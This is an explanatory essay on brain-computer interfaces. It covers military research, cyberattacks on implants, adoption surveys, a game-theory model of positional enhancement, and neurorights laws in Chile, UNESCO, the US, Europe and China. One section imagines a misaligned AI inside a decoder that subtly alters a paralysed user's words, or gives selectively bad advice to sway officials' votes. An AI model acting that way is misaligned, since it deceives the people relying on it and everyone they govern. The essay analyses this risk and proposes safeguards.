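DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried to give healthy soldiers a brain interface without surgery. Its *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) announced funding for six teams, under a programme called N3, to each develop a wearable device that could both read from the brain and write to it. DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* lists controlling drones and defending computer networks as possible uses. The agency wanted the devices within four years, which the leader of one team called "an aggressive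 timeline" in IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*.

The research organisation Battelle led one of the teams, which worked on tiny particles that convert magnetic energy into electrical energy and back. After the first phase, the team reported that it had demonstrated the main physics needed to activate neurons without contact. This was progress, but still a long way from a pilot flying drones by thought. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer for the UN's disarmament research institute, appeared in November 2025, more than six years after DARPA chose the teams. It still described military uses as being at a very early stage, and much of the research had not left the laboratory.

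DARPA's funding has produced clearer results in patients. It helped pay for the first human trial of the hippocampal memory prosthesis, and for an implant that let a paralysed woman operate a flight simulator. A commenter on Rafferty's draft described a DARPA programme in which analysts wearing scalp electrodes searched images ten times as fast with no loss of accuracy. That speed could matter in intelligence work, but if software could find the targets itself, analysts would not need to look at every image.

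In July 2018, Binnendijk and colleagues ran a one-day game to find out how soldiers might use better BCIs. They gave technical and military experts a set of imaginary tools and the two missions of clearing a building and responding to an ambush while evacuating a casualty. Two RAND analysts played the enemy in the last stage. The players chose every tool at least twice, but most often picked those for making decisions with machines, controlling equipment directly and improving physical performance. They rarely picked cognitive enhancement or training, perhaps because the missions were too short for either to help.

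The game shows what soldiers might want if the devices worked. The players doubted whether some tools would be reliable in combat, and noted that a radio could already carry simple messages. Many players with operational experience expected that humans with rifles would still do the shooting inside buildings, because the job needed judgement and somebody had to be accountable.

In a joint 2021 report, *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, the British Ministry of Defence and the German armed forces' planning office argued that the winners of future wars would be those who best combined people with machines. They also argued that governments might decide whether to augment soldiers based on national interest before the ethical arguments were settled. That gives Britain and Germany a reason to study augmentation, but it also shows how a race could start, with each country enhancing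 its soldiers because it expected its rivals to do so, even if no army had yet gained much from it.

Mantellassi and Madziwa, drawing on a 2024 NATO report, describe a more modest use. Commanders might monitor soldiers' brains to notice when someone's attention was failing, then order a rest, a change of task or some stimulation. Brain imaging is still too expensive and bulky for most field use, but simpler recording methods are getting closer to being practical there. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a $1.2 million project in which the US Air Force and the start-up Neurable are testing whether headsets with scalp electrodes can track mental fitness. They will compare people's brain activity with their performance on memory and other tasks, both with and without enough sleep. The headset might help identify pilots who need rest, but it would not make them more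 intelligent.

Military planners are preparing for enhanced personnel. The U.S. Air Force's *AFD35 Discovery Navigation*, a guide to developing doctrine, lists "integration of enhanced Airmen" into command among the subjects of expected recommendations.

### Enhanced soldiers, AI advisers and autonomous weapons

Controlling a swarm of drones is one of the most commonly proposed military uses of a BCI. Suppose each drone needs a decision once a minute, and its operator takes five seconds to decide and one second to send the command. One operator can then manage ten drones. A perfect brain link would eliminate the second spent sending the command and raise the number to twelve. If better software let each drone go an hour between decisions, the same operator could manage 600 with ordinary controls. A NATO study in 2009 concluded that having one person control several vehicles was at best "very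 ambitious". Since then, giving the vehicles more autonomy has been the easier way to achieve it.

Binnendijk and colleagues raise the possibility that AI will make combat so fast that only people with brain interfaces can take a meaningful part in it. But their game also raised the question of whether a BCI could overcome the time a human needs to decide. If it can't, an army will have to choose between slowing its machines down and leaving the human out. An autonomous weapon also has an advantage when an enemy jams radio signals, because it can carry on without contact with an operator.

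A soldier could get most of an implant's benefits from an AI adviser whose warnings came through an earpiece or visor, and would need a brain interface only if those were too slow or distracting. The interface might, for instance, help a soldier steer a robot while carrying a rifle. An army that used it would then be somewhat more dangerous to enemy soldiers and nearby civilians, but an army with good drones would be similarly dangerous.

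More worryingly, commanders might use implants to control their own troops, suppressing a soldier's fear or influencing his decisions by stimulating his brain. Mantellassi and Madziwa list this as one of the more speculative potential applications. James Giordano of the US National Defense University, speaking for himself, told Marine Corps Times that enforced use of such devices could create "a very dystopian basis for behavioral control".

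A device that stopped soldiers from feeling pity or doubt could endanger people without implants in a way that one that only made soldiers faster would not. Troops have sometimes refused to fire on crowds of protesters, and governments have fallen as a result. With such a device, a government could rely on its soldiers to shoot. The danger to protesters would come from the government and its commanders, who would be using the soldiers. Autonomous weapons would also remove the protection that soldiers' refusal provides, and they don't require an understanding of the brain, so a government could probably get them sooner.

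Implants could also make it harder to punish whoever was responsible for an unlawful killing. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that an operator might be unable to tell a machine's input from his own thoughts. He could then blame the device, his commander could blame him, and the manufacturer could blame them both.

### Attacks on implanted devices

Researchers have demonstrated that networked BCIs are vulnerable to cyberattacks, according to a review by Mantellassi and Madziwa. An intruder might copy the data, stop the device working or feed it false signals, which could produce movements the user didn't intend. The GAO, a US congressional watchdog, also warns about exposed brain data and interference with devices. Mantellassi and Madziwa avoid the term "brain hacking" because it has no clear definition and people use it for many different things. They also consider it inaccurate for cyberattacks,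 since the intruder breaks into a connected device and not the brain.

Other implants show that the concern is realistic. In 2017, the FDA approved a software update to address security weaknesses in about 465,000 American pacemakers, though it knew of no patients harmed by an attack. Designers of medical implants must also balance security against emergency access, because restrictions that keep attackers out may also prevent a doctor from adjusting the device.

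The harm an attacker could do depends on the device. An attack on a speech implant might expose private conversations or leave the user unable to communicate. A device that stimulates the brain could cause direct physical harm. Binnendijk and colleagues think an attacker might be able to send commands or even thoughts to someone's brain in the distant future. Artificial vision is a nearer concern. Giordano points out that the AI in one experimental system for blind people adjusts itself without supervision, so even without an attack it might leave things out of the picture or delay the picture. The system is used only in clinical trials, and its developers protect it with encryption and isolated hardware.

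In nearly all these cases, the user is the person in danger. Attackers could also harm other people through whatever the user controls, such as a robotic arm, a bank account or a weapon. If someone faked an officer's approval for a strike, the danger to the victims would come from the attacker, who might be able to do the same with the officer's stolen password. The officer can change a password or replace a laptop, but replacing an implant may require surgery.

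Stolen brain data may also become more revealing over time. Experts interviewed by Sternstein expect better AI to extract more from old data and perhaps identify the people it came from, although Neurable told her that a thief couldn't make sense of its encrypted recordings. This matters most for users, who in many places have little legal protection for mental privacy.

A widely used device can also fail for many users at once, as any shared safeguard can. If 1,000 officials had implants running the same software, an attacker who found one weakness could compromise all of them, which would be much harder for a state to survive than the compromise of ten.

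### If a misaligned AI influenced many users

A misaligned AI would not need to break in if it were already part of the device, either as the decoder or as an agent acting on the decoder's output. Security measures that keep strangers out would not stop authorised software from misrepresenting its user. Copies of one AI could also influence millions of people at once and adapt to each of them, whereas a human attacker has limited time and must choose whom to target.

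People already defer to AI without any implant. Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, describes an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which participants followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80% of the time. He fears that a device combining AI with brain stimulation would make this worse, because it could alter someone's attention or mood without their noticing. He compares this to autocorrect, which sometimes changes the meaning of a message before the writer sees it.

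The experiment shows that a misaligned AI could do a lot of damage through a screen. A brain interface might also let it learn which arguments or images moved a particular user by reading the brain, and change how the user felt about them by writing to it. Reading is closer to existing technology, since simple brain recordings already give some information about attention and emotion. But an AI can also learn what persuades people from their replies, and nobody has shown that brain signals would help it much more.

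Shared influence is dangerous even when each person seems only slightly less reliable. Suppose nine officials vote on a decision and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. If they all follow one AI that is wrong 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong just as often as the AI. A misaligned AI could do worse by giving good advice on minor matters and bad advice on the votes that affected its goals. The AI would endanger everyone the officials governed, whether or not they had implants. The danger would be the same if the officials got the AI's advice on laptops, unless implants made officials less able to doubt it.

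People who can't speak or type without a decoder would be vulnerable much sooner. The language model in T15's system already chooses among possible sentences, and he can see and correct its choices. If a misaligned model subtly changed a person's words, the changes might look like ordinary decoding errors, and any complaint would have to pass through the same model. A separate way to answer yes or no, such as an eye movement that a carer could read directly, would let the person report the problem.

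## Surveys and historical comparisons: who would adopt enhancement and whether a gap would last

If enhanced people gained power over others, the damage would depend on how many people remained unenhanced and for how long. Surveys give some idea of who would want an implant, and the history of older technologies suggests how fast implants might spread.

### What Americans told Pew

The usual baseline is Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in March 2022. Pew surveyed 10,260 American adults in the first week of November 2021, according to *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology* in Becker's Hospital Review. It asked about "computer chip implants in the brain" that would let people process information more quickly and accurately. Of the respondents, 20% wanted an implant for themselves and 78% did not. Widespread use would be a good idea for society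 according to 13% and a bad one according to 56%, and the rest weren't sure.

Sixty percent of respondents thought most people would feel pressure to get an implant if implants became common. Some 57% expected the gap between richer and poorer Americans to widen, and 10% expected it to narrow. Most (62%) thought implants would probably make people more productive at work, but only 24% thought they would improve people's judgement. Some 83% wanted a stricter safety standard than the one for medical devices, though respondents split almost evenly on whether they worried more that the government would regulate implants too much or too little.

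Pew asked whether widespread use of brain implants would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 59% said it would. Some of them could still strongly oppose implants and find them only slightly more acceptable with a switch, so the result doesn't show how many people would consider getting one. *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) nevertheless reported it as six in ten Americans being willing to consider an implant with an off switch.

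When Pew asked a similar question in 2016, 32% said they wanted a chip, according to McKnight's Senior Living. A difference in wording could partly or wholly explain why the share was much lower in 2021. The 2016 question described a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information", according to Pew Research Center's report, while the later one described a smaller benefit.

### Later surveys and other countries

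YouGov (2024) asked people in 17 countries and territories whether they would consider having a chip implanted in their brain if it reached the market. In Japan, Nakazawa, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of Attitudes toward Willingness to Use Enhancement Technologies*, described four methods of enhancement, some much more invasive than others.

For *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (2025), El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues asked 806 people in the UK which kinds of BCI they would consider for various purposes. Of those people, 13% would consider a surgical device to improve their memory or attention, compared with 78% if they were completely paralysed. These figures differ from the published ones, which are percentages of answers rather than of people, because each person could give more than one answer. The sample doesn't represent the country,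 since most people were recruited through an online panel and two-thirds had degrees.

Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) report a more recent American survey in *Human Enhancement Technologies*. In October 2025 they showed each of 5,556 respondents one imaginary technology, chosen at random, and asked, "If you could obtain this technology today, would you adopt it?" The technology was either an implant or a form of gene editing, and it would improve skin, resistance to infection, or memory and concentration.

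| Where and when | People | What they were asked about | Willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2021 | 10,260 | A brain chip for processing information | 20% |
| Japan, published 2022 | 1,258 | Four methods of enhancement | About 20% |
| UK, 2023–24 | 806 | A surgical BCI for memory or attention | 13% |
| UK, 2023–24 | 806 | The same without surgery | 48% |
| 17 countries and territories, 2024 | 500 to 2,002 in each | A brain chip, purpose not stated | 20% |
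| United States, 2025 | 5,556 | An implant or gene editing, for various purposes | 53% |

Answers varied widely across the 17 places. Only 11% of people in the United States and Great Britain would consider a chip, compared with 38% in India, where YouGov surveyed only city dwellers.

Immordino and colleagues described the implants as small devices "on or within the body" that release medication or stimulation, and did not mention opening the skull. The version that improved memory also came with better career prospects. The 53% therefore doesn't show that Americans have warmed to brain implants. Based on their regression, about half of Americans would adopt an implant that raised memory and concentration above typical levels, or about 45% if it carried a 1% chance of severe, lasting side effects.

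Describing a technology as enhancing rather than restorative cut adoption by 5.5 percentage points. Replacing side effects such as a rash with ones such as neurological damage cut it by about the same amount. Immordino and colleagues attribute the first result to the label alone. That seems too strong, because healthy people reading the restorative version may have imagined having the impairment, which would make the treatment worth more to them.

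People who said no to a technology for health or productivity could then name a benefit that would change their minds, such as a doubled salary. About 28% of everyone shown these technologies said that no benefit would, and for productivity technologies the figure was 33%. Only about 6% wanted a ban, while 44% chose strict regulation and 32% moderate regulation. Even among those who would never adopt, only about 13% wanted to stop everyone else from doing so.

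British opinion on regulation looks similar, with 83% wanting strict rules. (The printed question asks about strict rules "even if it means technological progress", probably omitting a word like "slower".) 40% expected BCIs to increase inequality, and 23% disagreed. In the American survey, 45% of those asked beforehand thought enhancement would mainly benefit the wealthy, and 27% thought it would be available to everyone.

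Fewer people want to pay for other people's enhancements. In the UK sample, 18% thought the government or insurers should cover BCIs for healthy people, and 57% disagreed. Immordino and colleagues conclude that Americans favour subsidising productivity enhancement, but they base this on a comparison with cosmetic treatments. Across all the technologies, average agreement with subsidies was 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, slightly below the 4.9 for taxing users.

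### What people's answers about an unavailable product can show

These surveys are much better at showing what people prefer than how many would buy. In a German experiment with 1,089 people, *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology* (Sattler and Pietralla, 2022) randomly varied whether a BCI was for treatment or enhancement and whether it needed surgery. People were more willing to use it if it was for treatment, and if it didn't need surgery. In a separate German survey, reported in heise online's *Bitkom survey*, 82% of those open to a chip implant said they would get one to treat a serious illness. Studies using different methods in several countries find the same order of preference, so it is probably real.

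The level of demand is uncertain. Estimates for the United States run from 11% to about half, depending on the question, and none of the respondents had seen the device, met a user or received a quote for the surgery. Attitudes can also change quickly once a technology works. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that conceiving babies in a laboratory was against God's will. In 1978, just after the first such baby was born, more than half said they would use the method if they couldn't otherwise have children. That was a treatment for infertility, so it may be a poor guide to enhancement, but it suggests that some people who now say they would never use the device might change their minds.

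People can also overstate their interest, because saying yes in a survey doesn't commit them to anything. According to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026), the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that 39% of 500 American consumers were interested in brain sensing without surgery, for sleep, focus or mood. The firm backs start-ups, so it has a reason to look for new markets, and interest in a headband is weak evidence of interest in surgery.

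Two studies of about 200 people each give little reason to expect that the cleverest people would rush to adopt enhancement, though money could still decide who got a device. In *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026) describe a "rich-get-richer" hypothesis, in which clever people are keener on enhancement and gain more from it, and a "compensation" hypothesis, in which people with lower ability are keener and catch up. Neither measured nor self-rated intelligence consistently predicted willingness to use enhancement. An interest in science fiction did, though only weakly.

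### Buchanan's argument that useful technologies spread

Allen Buchanan, who doubts that enhancement could raise anyone's moral status, is also fairly optimistic about access. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he treats literacy, numeracy, vaccines and computers as enhancements that people already have. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many valuable innovations start with a few people and spread as they get cheaper.
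2. Many also help people who don't use them. A vaccinated neighbour is less likely to infect you, and a more productive scientist may discover a drug that you need.
3. Some become more useful to each user as others adopt them. The only person with a telephone has nobody to call.
4. Governments gain from a more productive population, so they have a reason to promote such innovations, as they do with schools.

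He doesn't think that any of this happens automatically, and he regards slow spread as an injustice that institutions should address. The record bears out his caution as well as his optimism. These figures are approximate:

| Technology | Start | Later reach | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | About 3200 BC | Half the world's adults could read, about 1950 | About 5,000 years |
| Measles vaccine | US licence, 1963 | First dose for nearly three-quarters of infants worldwide, 1990 | 27 years |
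| Mobile phone | First commercial network, 1979 | One subscription for every two people, 2007 | 28 years |
| Cochlear implant | US approval, 1984 | Usually estimated at under 10% of eligible American adults, 2020s | About 40 years so far |
| Covid-19 vaccine | First use outside trials, December 2020 | One dose for half the world, late 2021 | Under a year |
| ChatGPT | Launch, November 2022 | 800 million weekly users, October 2025 | 3 years |

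The technologies that spread fastest were cheap or free to users, and none needed a specialist to do more for each person than give an injection. Poor people still usually waited longer. Hundreds of millions of adults still can't read, and when half the world had received a Covid-19 vaccine, only about 4% of people in low-income countries had.

Literacy is also the clearest case of a group defending its advantage. Before the American Civil War, several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. After Reconstruction, Southern officials used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Reading was valuable and cost little to teach, but people in power had reasons to stop it from spreading. The first step of Buchanan's argument is much stronger when nobody powerful benefits from the gap.

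Cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve, resemble brain implants more closely than anything else in the table. They require surgery and years of support. In some rich countries that screen newborns and pay for the device, most profoundly deaf children get one. Uptake is much lower among adults, even in the United States, where insurance often covers the cost. Many adults never get a referral or don't want an operation, and some Deaf people don't regard deafness as something to fix. If few people with hearing loss have taken up a device that works, healthy people might be even slower to accept one with a smaller benefit.

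AI subscriptions show that a technology can spread widely while few people get its best version, so the number of users doesn't measure this gap. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it. OpenAI sold plans at $20 and $200 a month. The more expensive one cost $2,400 a year, which is more than many people in poor countries earn.

### What would help or slow an implant

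Surgery is the biggest obstacle to adoption. In the UK survey, 74% said the risk of implantation would stop them getting an invasive BCI, and 64% said the same about the risk of removal. Surgery also limits supply, because the world has only about 50,000 neurosurgeons. If each put in two implants a day, 250 days a year, and did no other work, they would need 40 years to reach a billion people. Robots could speed this up, and a method without surgery could avoid the problem. The World Economic Forum's 2013 forecast *Will we tool up our own brains?* described it as conceivable that such a method would work well within ten years, but thirteen years later the fastest interfaces still need surgery.

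About 67% of the UK sample named the cost of buying and maintaining a device as a concern, and 62% named the risk that it would stop working. A phone can work for years without its manufacturer's support, but a decoder may need regular retraining. Designers could make upkeep easier by copying the cochlear implant, whose users can replace the external processor without another operation.

Upgrades could keep a gap open even after everyone had an implant. Suppose companies release a better model every three years and each model takes twelve years to reach ordinary buyers. Those buyers would always be four models behind the rich. If each model were 5% better than the last, the rich would have implants about 22% better than everyone else's. If each were twice as good as the last, they would have implants sixteen times as good. This has mostly not been a problem with phones, because a cheap one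 can do nearly everything that matters, but nobody knows whether that would be true of implants.

Access to the best AI could also stay unequal among people with the same implant. Software can improve without surgery, so a company could give all its users better AI overnight or sell it only to those who paid more.

In China, the scientist Yao Dezhong hopes to see BCIs in practical public use within three to five years, according to Dawn's *Expert hopes China will embrace brain-computer tech in 3-5 years* (2026). That seems possible for patients and for headbands, but current trials and eligibility rules make it much less likely for implants in healthy people.

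### Why people might adopt something that makes them worse off

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it, such as first place in a race. Suppose Anna and Ben are competing for a promotion, and each can get an implant. Getting it means a loss of 4, counting money, risk and discomfort. If only one of them gets it, that person gains 10 from the advantage and the other loses 10. If both do, the advantages cancel out. Each cell lists Anna's result first.

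| | Ben does not adopt | Ben adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Anna does not adopt | 0, 0 | −10, 6 |
| Anna adopts | 6, −10 | −4, −4 |

If Ben doesn't adopt, Anna gets 6 by adopting and 0 by refusing. If he does, she gets −4 by adopting and −10 by refusing. She does better by adopting either way, and so does he. They both end up at −4, having had skull surgery without improving their chances of promotion. They could agree to refuse, but each would gain 6 by breaking the agreement, and an implant may be hard to see.

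Now suppose the implant also gives its owner a benefit of 7 unrelated to rank, such as remembering more of what they read.

| | Ben does not adopt | Ben adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Anna does not adopt | 0, 0 | −10, 13 |
| Anna adopts | 13, −10 | 3, 3 |

They both adopt again, but this time each gains 3. Universal adoption leaves people better off whenever the general benefit is greater than the cost of 4. Most real enhancements would probably combine a general benefit with a competitive advantage. A better memory helps a student beat other applicants to a university place and also helps her understand the course.

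Since Anna and Ben adopt in both cases, rapid uptake doesn't show that a technology has made people better off. To find out whether it has, researchers would have to measure something that doesn't depend on rank, such as whether patients of enhanced doctors recover more often.

The pressure also depends on the size of the advantage. If an implant gave Anna an advantage worth only 1 over a rival using the same AI on a laptop, and no general benefit, adopting alone would leave her at −3, so she wouldn't get one. Today's devices give healthy people no measured advantage over their hands and voices, so they have no reason to start the race. But people act on what they expect, so employers or parents could start it with a device that did nothing if enough of them believed it was worth 10.

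### Those who cannot or will not adopt

In both versions of the game, someone who goes without while their rival adopts loses 10. The loss is the same whether they couldn't afford the device, had a medical condition that ruled out surgery, or refused on principle. A lower price would help only in the first case, and a safer operation might help in the second.

Suppose Anna's objection to having a device in her brain lowers the value of adopting by *m*. In the second game, if Ben adopts, Anna gets 3 − *m* by adopting and −10 by refusing, so she refuses only if *m* is greater than 13. The people who turned down a doubled salary in the American survey may object that strongly, or they may not have imagined losing their jobs. D. Scott Phoenix's prediction that holdouts will give in assumes that nearly everyone's *m* is small.

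Under Buchanan's second step, non-users might also gain. If Ben's implant helps him do work that benefits Anna, her loss shrinks, and a benefit worth more than 10 would leave her better off than if implants had never existed. A medical discovery could easily be worth that much to her, but she would be hurt if Ben used the implant to beat her to a promotion or win a lawsuit against her.

Wikler's point about a majority that arranges society to suit itself matters most when few people are left out. Shops and employers would have good reason to keep accommodating people who refused implants if they were a third of the population, but hardly anyone would design anything for them if they were only 2%.

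## Laws on brain interfaces and proposals for access to enhancement

As of the end of 2026, most laws on brain interfaces protect the people who use the devices, though many protect only their data, and hardly any deal with people who don't use them. Philosophers and campaigners have suggested ways to share enhancement fairly or to limit what it can do, but these remain proposals.

### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv case

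Campaigners use the word "neurorights" for legal rights that protect the brain, brain data and mental privacy, and in some versions fair access to enhancement. Chile acted first, in October 2021, by amending the article of its constitution that protects life and physical and mental integrity. The amendment requires legislation to protect "brain activity and information derived from it", in the translation used in ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights*.

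Guido Girardi, who had helped start the reform as a senator, then tested it in court. He had used the Insight, a headset that records brain activity through the scalp, and its American maker, Emotiv, had kept his recordings. On 9 August 2023, the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete them. The court also told Chile's public health institute and customs service to make sure the headset, which had no customs certificate, complied with the law.

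The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who founded the Neurorights Foundation and had discussed the amendment with Girardi beforehand, welcomed the unanimous decision, telling the Thomson Reuters Foundation that it was "a real foot in the door for future brain jurisprudence". Cippitani and Pasquino call it a landmark. But ordinary privacy and consumer law can get someone's personal data deleted and an uncertified product checked, so the ruling shows little about what the amendment adds.

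Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* raises two questions that the amendment leaves open: how far the protection extends once software has turned a brain signal into a score or a profile, and which institution should supervise the result. Speech implants make the problem worse because every sentence that T15's decoder produces is information derived from brain activity. On a literal reading, anyone who received a text message from him would be holding protected brain data. A more detailed bill was still pending when Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri published *Neuroderechos en Chile*, their critical notes on the reform. The constitutional text also does not settle who may have an enhancement or what an enhanced person owes to others.

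### UNESCO's Recommendation

In November 2025, the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology that goes further than any country has. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* explains that the Recommendation is not legally binding but could become a starting point for laws, much as UNESCO's earlier text on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

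According to the slides *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (Feinholz, 2026), the draft already treated enhancement as a separate policy area. Under the final text, as Inside Privacy summarises it, states should prohibit "any direct or indirect pressure" on people to use enhancement, as well as enhancement that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity. They should also publish guidance on which uses are acceptable.

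Both prohibitions are hard to apply. An implant that helped its owner win promotions would reduce other people's chances, so a strict reading of "equal opportunity" would forbid almost any enhancement that worked. The ban on pressure is clear when an employer demands that staff have surgery. But Anna and Ben, the two rivals for a promotion, each got an implant because the other might, so a state would have nobody to punish for pressuring them.

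Other provisions, which a brochure from three national commissions for UNESCO goes through by paragraph, are more definite. Neurotechnology at work must be voluntary, and workers must be able to opt out at any time. States must not use it for social control or to enforce political conformity, which is the danger Rafferty described. Healthy children should not be given it to improve their performance, which would rule out Alexandr Wang's hope of having children who grow up with an augmenting device.

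The Recommendation's provisions on access give priority to benefits for "human health and the common good", which everyone should receive regardless of income or location. States need only ensure that their policies on enhancement do not worsen inequality, so a government could comply by giving everyone an implant for enhancement or by banning such implants. The United States may not follow the Recommendation, since it announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

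### American laws on brain data

Six American states have laws on neural data, which is roughly information from measuring the nervous system. Colorado's took effect on 7 August 2024, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *You Read My Mind*. California followed that September, after votes of 38 to 0 and 76 to 0 in its legislature (Collins 2026, *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*). Montana and Connecticut joined them in 2025 (LexisNexis, *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam*). Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counts Vermont as the fifth. Delaware's governor signed the sixth law on 2 September 2026.

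When a constituent proposed the Colorado law to a legislator, she replied, "Who would be against people owning their own brain data?" (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Her reply helps to explain the lopsided votes. Privacy rules take nothing from voters and cost the state very little. It would be much harder to win support for guaranteed access to a $50,000 operation.

Colorado and Montana require companies to get express consent before handling neural data, whereas California mainly lets people limit what a company does with the data afterwards. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* compares the states' definitions of neural data. California's includes signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord and Connecticut's does not, so a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm would collect neural data under California's definition but not under Connecticut's. Delaware's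 law, which takes effect in January 2027, may be the most demanding. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, companies will need consent and may process sensitive data only as far as is reasonably necessary for purposes they have disclosed. The law also covers inferences that reveal sensitive data, whereas it is uncertain whether Chile's constitution does.

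Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises six rights, among them freedom of thought and "nondiscrimination in the development and application of neurotechnologies". That phrase could support a claim to fair access. But the act doesn't define its terms or set a penalty, so it is hard to see how anyone could use the right. An advisory council must recommend definitions and further protections by 15 January 2027. The version the House passed, Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), did include definitions, and it listed "cognitive liberty" where the final act has nondiscrimination. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes two Illinois bills that would let individuals sue to enforce their rights.

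California has also barred employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise workers' emotions or collect their neural data, starting in January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026). The penalty is up to $500 per violation. The law would probably stop a bank from monitoring its traders through their implants, but it would not stop the bank from promoting only traders who had bought their own implants, because that would not involve collecting neural data. The law text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) exempts some aviation and defence work where federal rules or contracts make the surveillance reasonably necessary.

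Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law. As Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that use brain data unfairly or deceptively, but only case by case, and it can't directly regulate medical devices. EPIC warns in *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) that another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, would prevent states from passing stronger protections. EPIC campaigns for privacy and is not neutral on the bill, but a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would leave some users worse off.

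U.S. Congress' *MIND Act of 2025* (2025) is a bill that would give the FTC a year to study neural data and recommend rules. It is unusual in mentioning inequality. Its opening section warns that when the same companies control neurotechnology, AI and digital platforms, the result may be manipulation and "exacerbation of existing social and economic disparities". Musk's ownership of both Neuralink and Grok is this sort of arrangement. The FTC would also consider ways to promote long-term support for BCI users, including standards that let devices work together. Such rules might have helped the people whose retinal implants were still in place when the manufacturer stopped supporting them.

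The bill would also restrict federal agencies, but only after a long delay. If it became law on 1 January 2027 and officials took all the time it allows them, agencies would have to obey the new limits from late August 2029. Even that date is optimistic, because the bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

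### Selling an implant to a healthy American

A company couldn't avoid FDA regulation by calling its implant a consumer product. American law defines a medical device to include anything "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", whether or not the buyer is ill. A memory implant would plainly qualify. A company might argue that an implant that only reads signals affects no bodily function, but this would be hard to defend for a device that a surgeon puts into the brain. The FDA's policy of leaving low-risk wellness products alone doesn't extend to implants.

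For a high-risk device, the FDA weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. A brain implant's benefit to a person with ALS is obvious, but faster trading or a better memory for names may not count as a benefit to a healthy person's health, and even a small risk of bleeding in the brain might outweigh it. However, the FDA has approved breast implants for cosmetic use, and lasers that correct the eyesight of people who could wear glasses. Approval for enhancement therefore seems possible if the evidence of safety is very good.

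Off-label use might come sooner. Once a device is legally on the market for one group of patients, a doctor can generally use it for others. Congress protected this practice, but the clause refers to treating "any condition or disease", so it may not protect a doctor who puts an implant in a healthy customer. Still, the FDA doesn't normally supervise individual doctors, and the main deterrents would be malpractice suits and state medical boards. No implant that reads a person's intentions is on general sale in the United States yet, and companies can give experimental ones only to people in approved studies. That will change if Neuralink wins approval to sell its implant for patients with ALS.

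An implant's manufacturer would have more control over off-label use than a drug's manufacturer has. A Neuralink implant is useless without Neuralink's decoder, which somebody has to train for each new user. The company can't legally promote the device for unapproved purposes, and if it knowingly trained decoders for healthy customers, regulators might conclude that it was selling an unapproved product. Off-label enhancement would therefore probably require a company willing to take a legal risk, as well as a willing surgeon.

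The FDA can also ban a device that presents an "unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury". In 2021, a federal court threw out a ban on using electric shock devices to stop people from harming themselves, because the FDA had banned one use of the devices and left others legal. Congress changed the law the next year to let the FDA ban particular uses of a device. The FDA could now forbid an implant for healthy people and keep it available to patients, but only to prevent deception or protect users from injury. It would have no grounds to ban an implant that was safe for its users but let them dominate everyone else.

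### Europe and China

The European Union's medical-device rules cover some products that have no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses. The list includes equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, which the European Commission put in the highest risk class in 2022. It does not clearly include a surgical implant that only records a healthy person's brain activity. The rules could therefore be stricter for a magnetic coil held against the head than for implanted electrodes. General product safety law would still apply to the implant, and regulators would probably try to close the gap.

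Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from selling AI that uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. Its explanatory text mentions machine-brain interfaces as one way this could happen, and a device that secretly steered its user's decisions would probably be illegal. The act also forbids employers and schools to use AI to infer emotions from bodily data, except for medical or safety reasons. But it doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law on surveillance at work also has a defence exemption, so some protections against coercion are weakest in defence, where a government has the strongest reason to coerce people.

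China addresses enhancement more directly. In February 2024, its science ministry published ethical guidelines for BCI research that give priority to restoring lost functions. Researchers may explore non-medical devices, such as ones that regulate attention, sleep or memory, if they follow strict rules and the benefit is clear. The guidelines are for researchers and might offer little guidance on who should be allowed to buy a finished product.

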